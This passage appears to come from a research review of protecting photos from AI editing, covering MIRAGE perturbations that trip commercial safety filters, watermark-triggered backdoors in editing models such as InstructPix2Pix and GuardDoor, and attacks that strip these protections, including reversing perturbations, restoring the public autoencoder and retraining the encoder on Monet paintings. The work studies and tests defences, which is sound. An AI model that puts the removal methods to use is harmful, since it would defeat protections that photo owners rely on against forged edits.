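| Reversing MIRAGE with four embedding models | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

This is much better resistance to compression than PhotoGuard has shown. The optimisation accounted for JPEG, but the type of system processing the photo probably matters too. A safety filter has a threshold, like a watermark detector, and the perturbation only has to push the photo across it. The MIRAGE paper also argues that companies would rather refuse some harmless edits than produce prohibited images, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

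The last row covers an attacker who knows the method. The attack runs MIRAGE's objective in reverse with a budget of 16/255 and takes fewer optimisation steps than the defence. It also damages some photos. If distorted edits count as successes for the defence, its success rate rises to 47.9% for GPT-Image-2 but stays below 15% for the other two services.

Smaller perturbations are less reliable. Between 75% and 90% of the 48 photos triggered a refusal at 8/255, and between 17% and 50% did at 4/255. The results also depend on filters that companies can change without notice. MIRAGE's success rate on Grok varied considerably within June 2026. A provider that learned of the method could train its filter to ignore these perturbations, and would have a reason to, because refusing harmless photos annoys customers. The same perturbation might also make a social network remove the owner's photo,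 but the developers did not test this.

### Training an editor to recognise protected photos

MIRAGE triggers a safety filter without the consent of the filter's operator. A provider willing to cooperate could instead train the editing model to recognise a protected photo, much as a watermark's owner trains a detector.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, retrained InstructPix2Pix to return one fixed picture when the input has a particular watermark and to edit other photos normally. With StegaStamp, the fixed picture appeared for 95.6% of watermarked photos and for none of the clean ones. RoSteALS, another neural watermark, reached 89.4%. VINE reached only 55.2%, and the fixed picture also appeared for 11.4% of clean photos. Chen and colleagues attribute this order to how far each watermark moves the photo's latent,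 which StegaStamp moves most. A watermark that its own decoder reads easily can therefore be a poor trigger for an editing model.

The retrained editor had the typical strengths and weaknesses of a watermark detector. With StegaStamp, it still responded to 85.1% of the photos after JPEG compression and 81.6% after added noise, but to only 19.7% after cropping and resizing and 1.9% after rotation. PhotoGuard, which has no trained reader, appeared to survive rotation but not mild compression. Giving the protection a trained reader seems to have reversed both results, although the two experiments used different photos and measures.

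In *GuardDoor* (2025), the provider retrains the editor's image encoder to turn protected photos into meaningless output, such as a black image. Owners send their photos to the provider, which adds the trigger that the encoder responds to and returns them. With the retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder from *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, owners can instead use an existing protection tool, Mist. A photo that Mist has altered by at most 2/255 decodes to a high-contrast pattern, while clean photos should look the same as before. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* measures protection by LPIPS, a perceptual distance, between edits of protected and clean images. For the faint perturbation, the distance was 0.225 on the original model and 0.751 on the retrained one.

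### When the attacker changes or retrains the model

A protection that relies on a model trained to respond to it works only if the forger uses that model. *PersGuard* (2025), which builds protection into models that people fine-tune to imitate a subject, acknowledges that it doesn't apply if the attacker starts from a clean model. MIRAGE has the same limitation because it relies on commercial filters, which local editors lack, and refusal rates were very low when the attacker edited photos locally. MIRAGE includes a few examples in which adding PhotoGuard's objective also spoils edits by a local FLUX model, but that model had been included in the optimisation.

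*Beyond User-Side Defenses* assumes that attackers can't obtain the original versions of the parts that the provider modified. This could be true of a new model released only in its protected form, but it isn't true of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its original autoencoder is public, so an attacker can swap it back in without any training.

An attacker could also use an unmodified model to clean the photo before giving it to the protected one. More than half of the MIRAGE photos survived this denoising attack, but nobody has tested it on the 2/255 trigger. EditorClean removed nearly all of Mist's effect on an ordinary editor, and Mist's perturbation budget was four times as large. However, a model trained to detect the trigger might respond to traces that don't affect an ordinary editor.

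If the weights are public, the attacker can retrain the model itself. The attacker runs Mist on some unprotected pictures to make pairs of clean and protected versions, then trains the encoder to reconstruct each protected picture as its clean original. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* tests this with 73 paintings by Monet.

| Version of the model | Protection before attack (LPIPS) | Protection after 20 epochs | Epochs until removal | Similarity to the original model on clean photos |
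|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained to respond to Mist | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 | 30.9 dB |
| Also trained against short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 | 29.8 dB |
| Also trained against longer simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | More than 20 | 25.7 dB |

Protection built in through ordinary retraining disappears after a single epoch. The attacked model then scores well below the original model's 0.225, probably because it has also learned to ignore what Mist does to an ordinary encoder. This makes it more useful to a forger than the version without built-in protection.

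The most resistant version simulates an attack during training. Once per epoch, the defender runs a longer attack on a copy of the model and records how far the weights move. The training then rewards the model for still responding to protected pictures after its weights have been shifted by that amount. Simulations of three to five steps don't help, because they barely move the weights towards where a real attack would leave them.

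This resistance makes the model worse for everyone who uses it. On clean photos, the similarity to the original model's reconstructions falls from 30.9 to 25.7 dB. A second training run with the same settings retained less protection after the attack, at 0.495 instead of 0.622. The test covers one attack, which changes only the encoder and isn't adapted to the defence. The developers describe the result as a delay on a single consumer graphics card, and warn artists not to rely on it for work they can't risk having edited.
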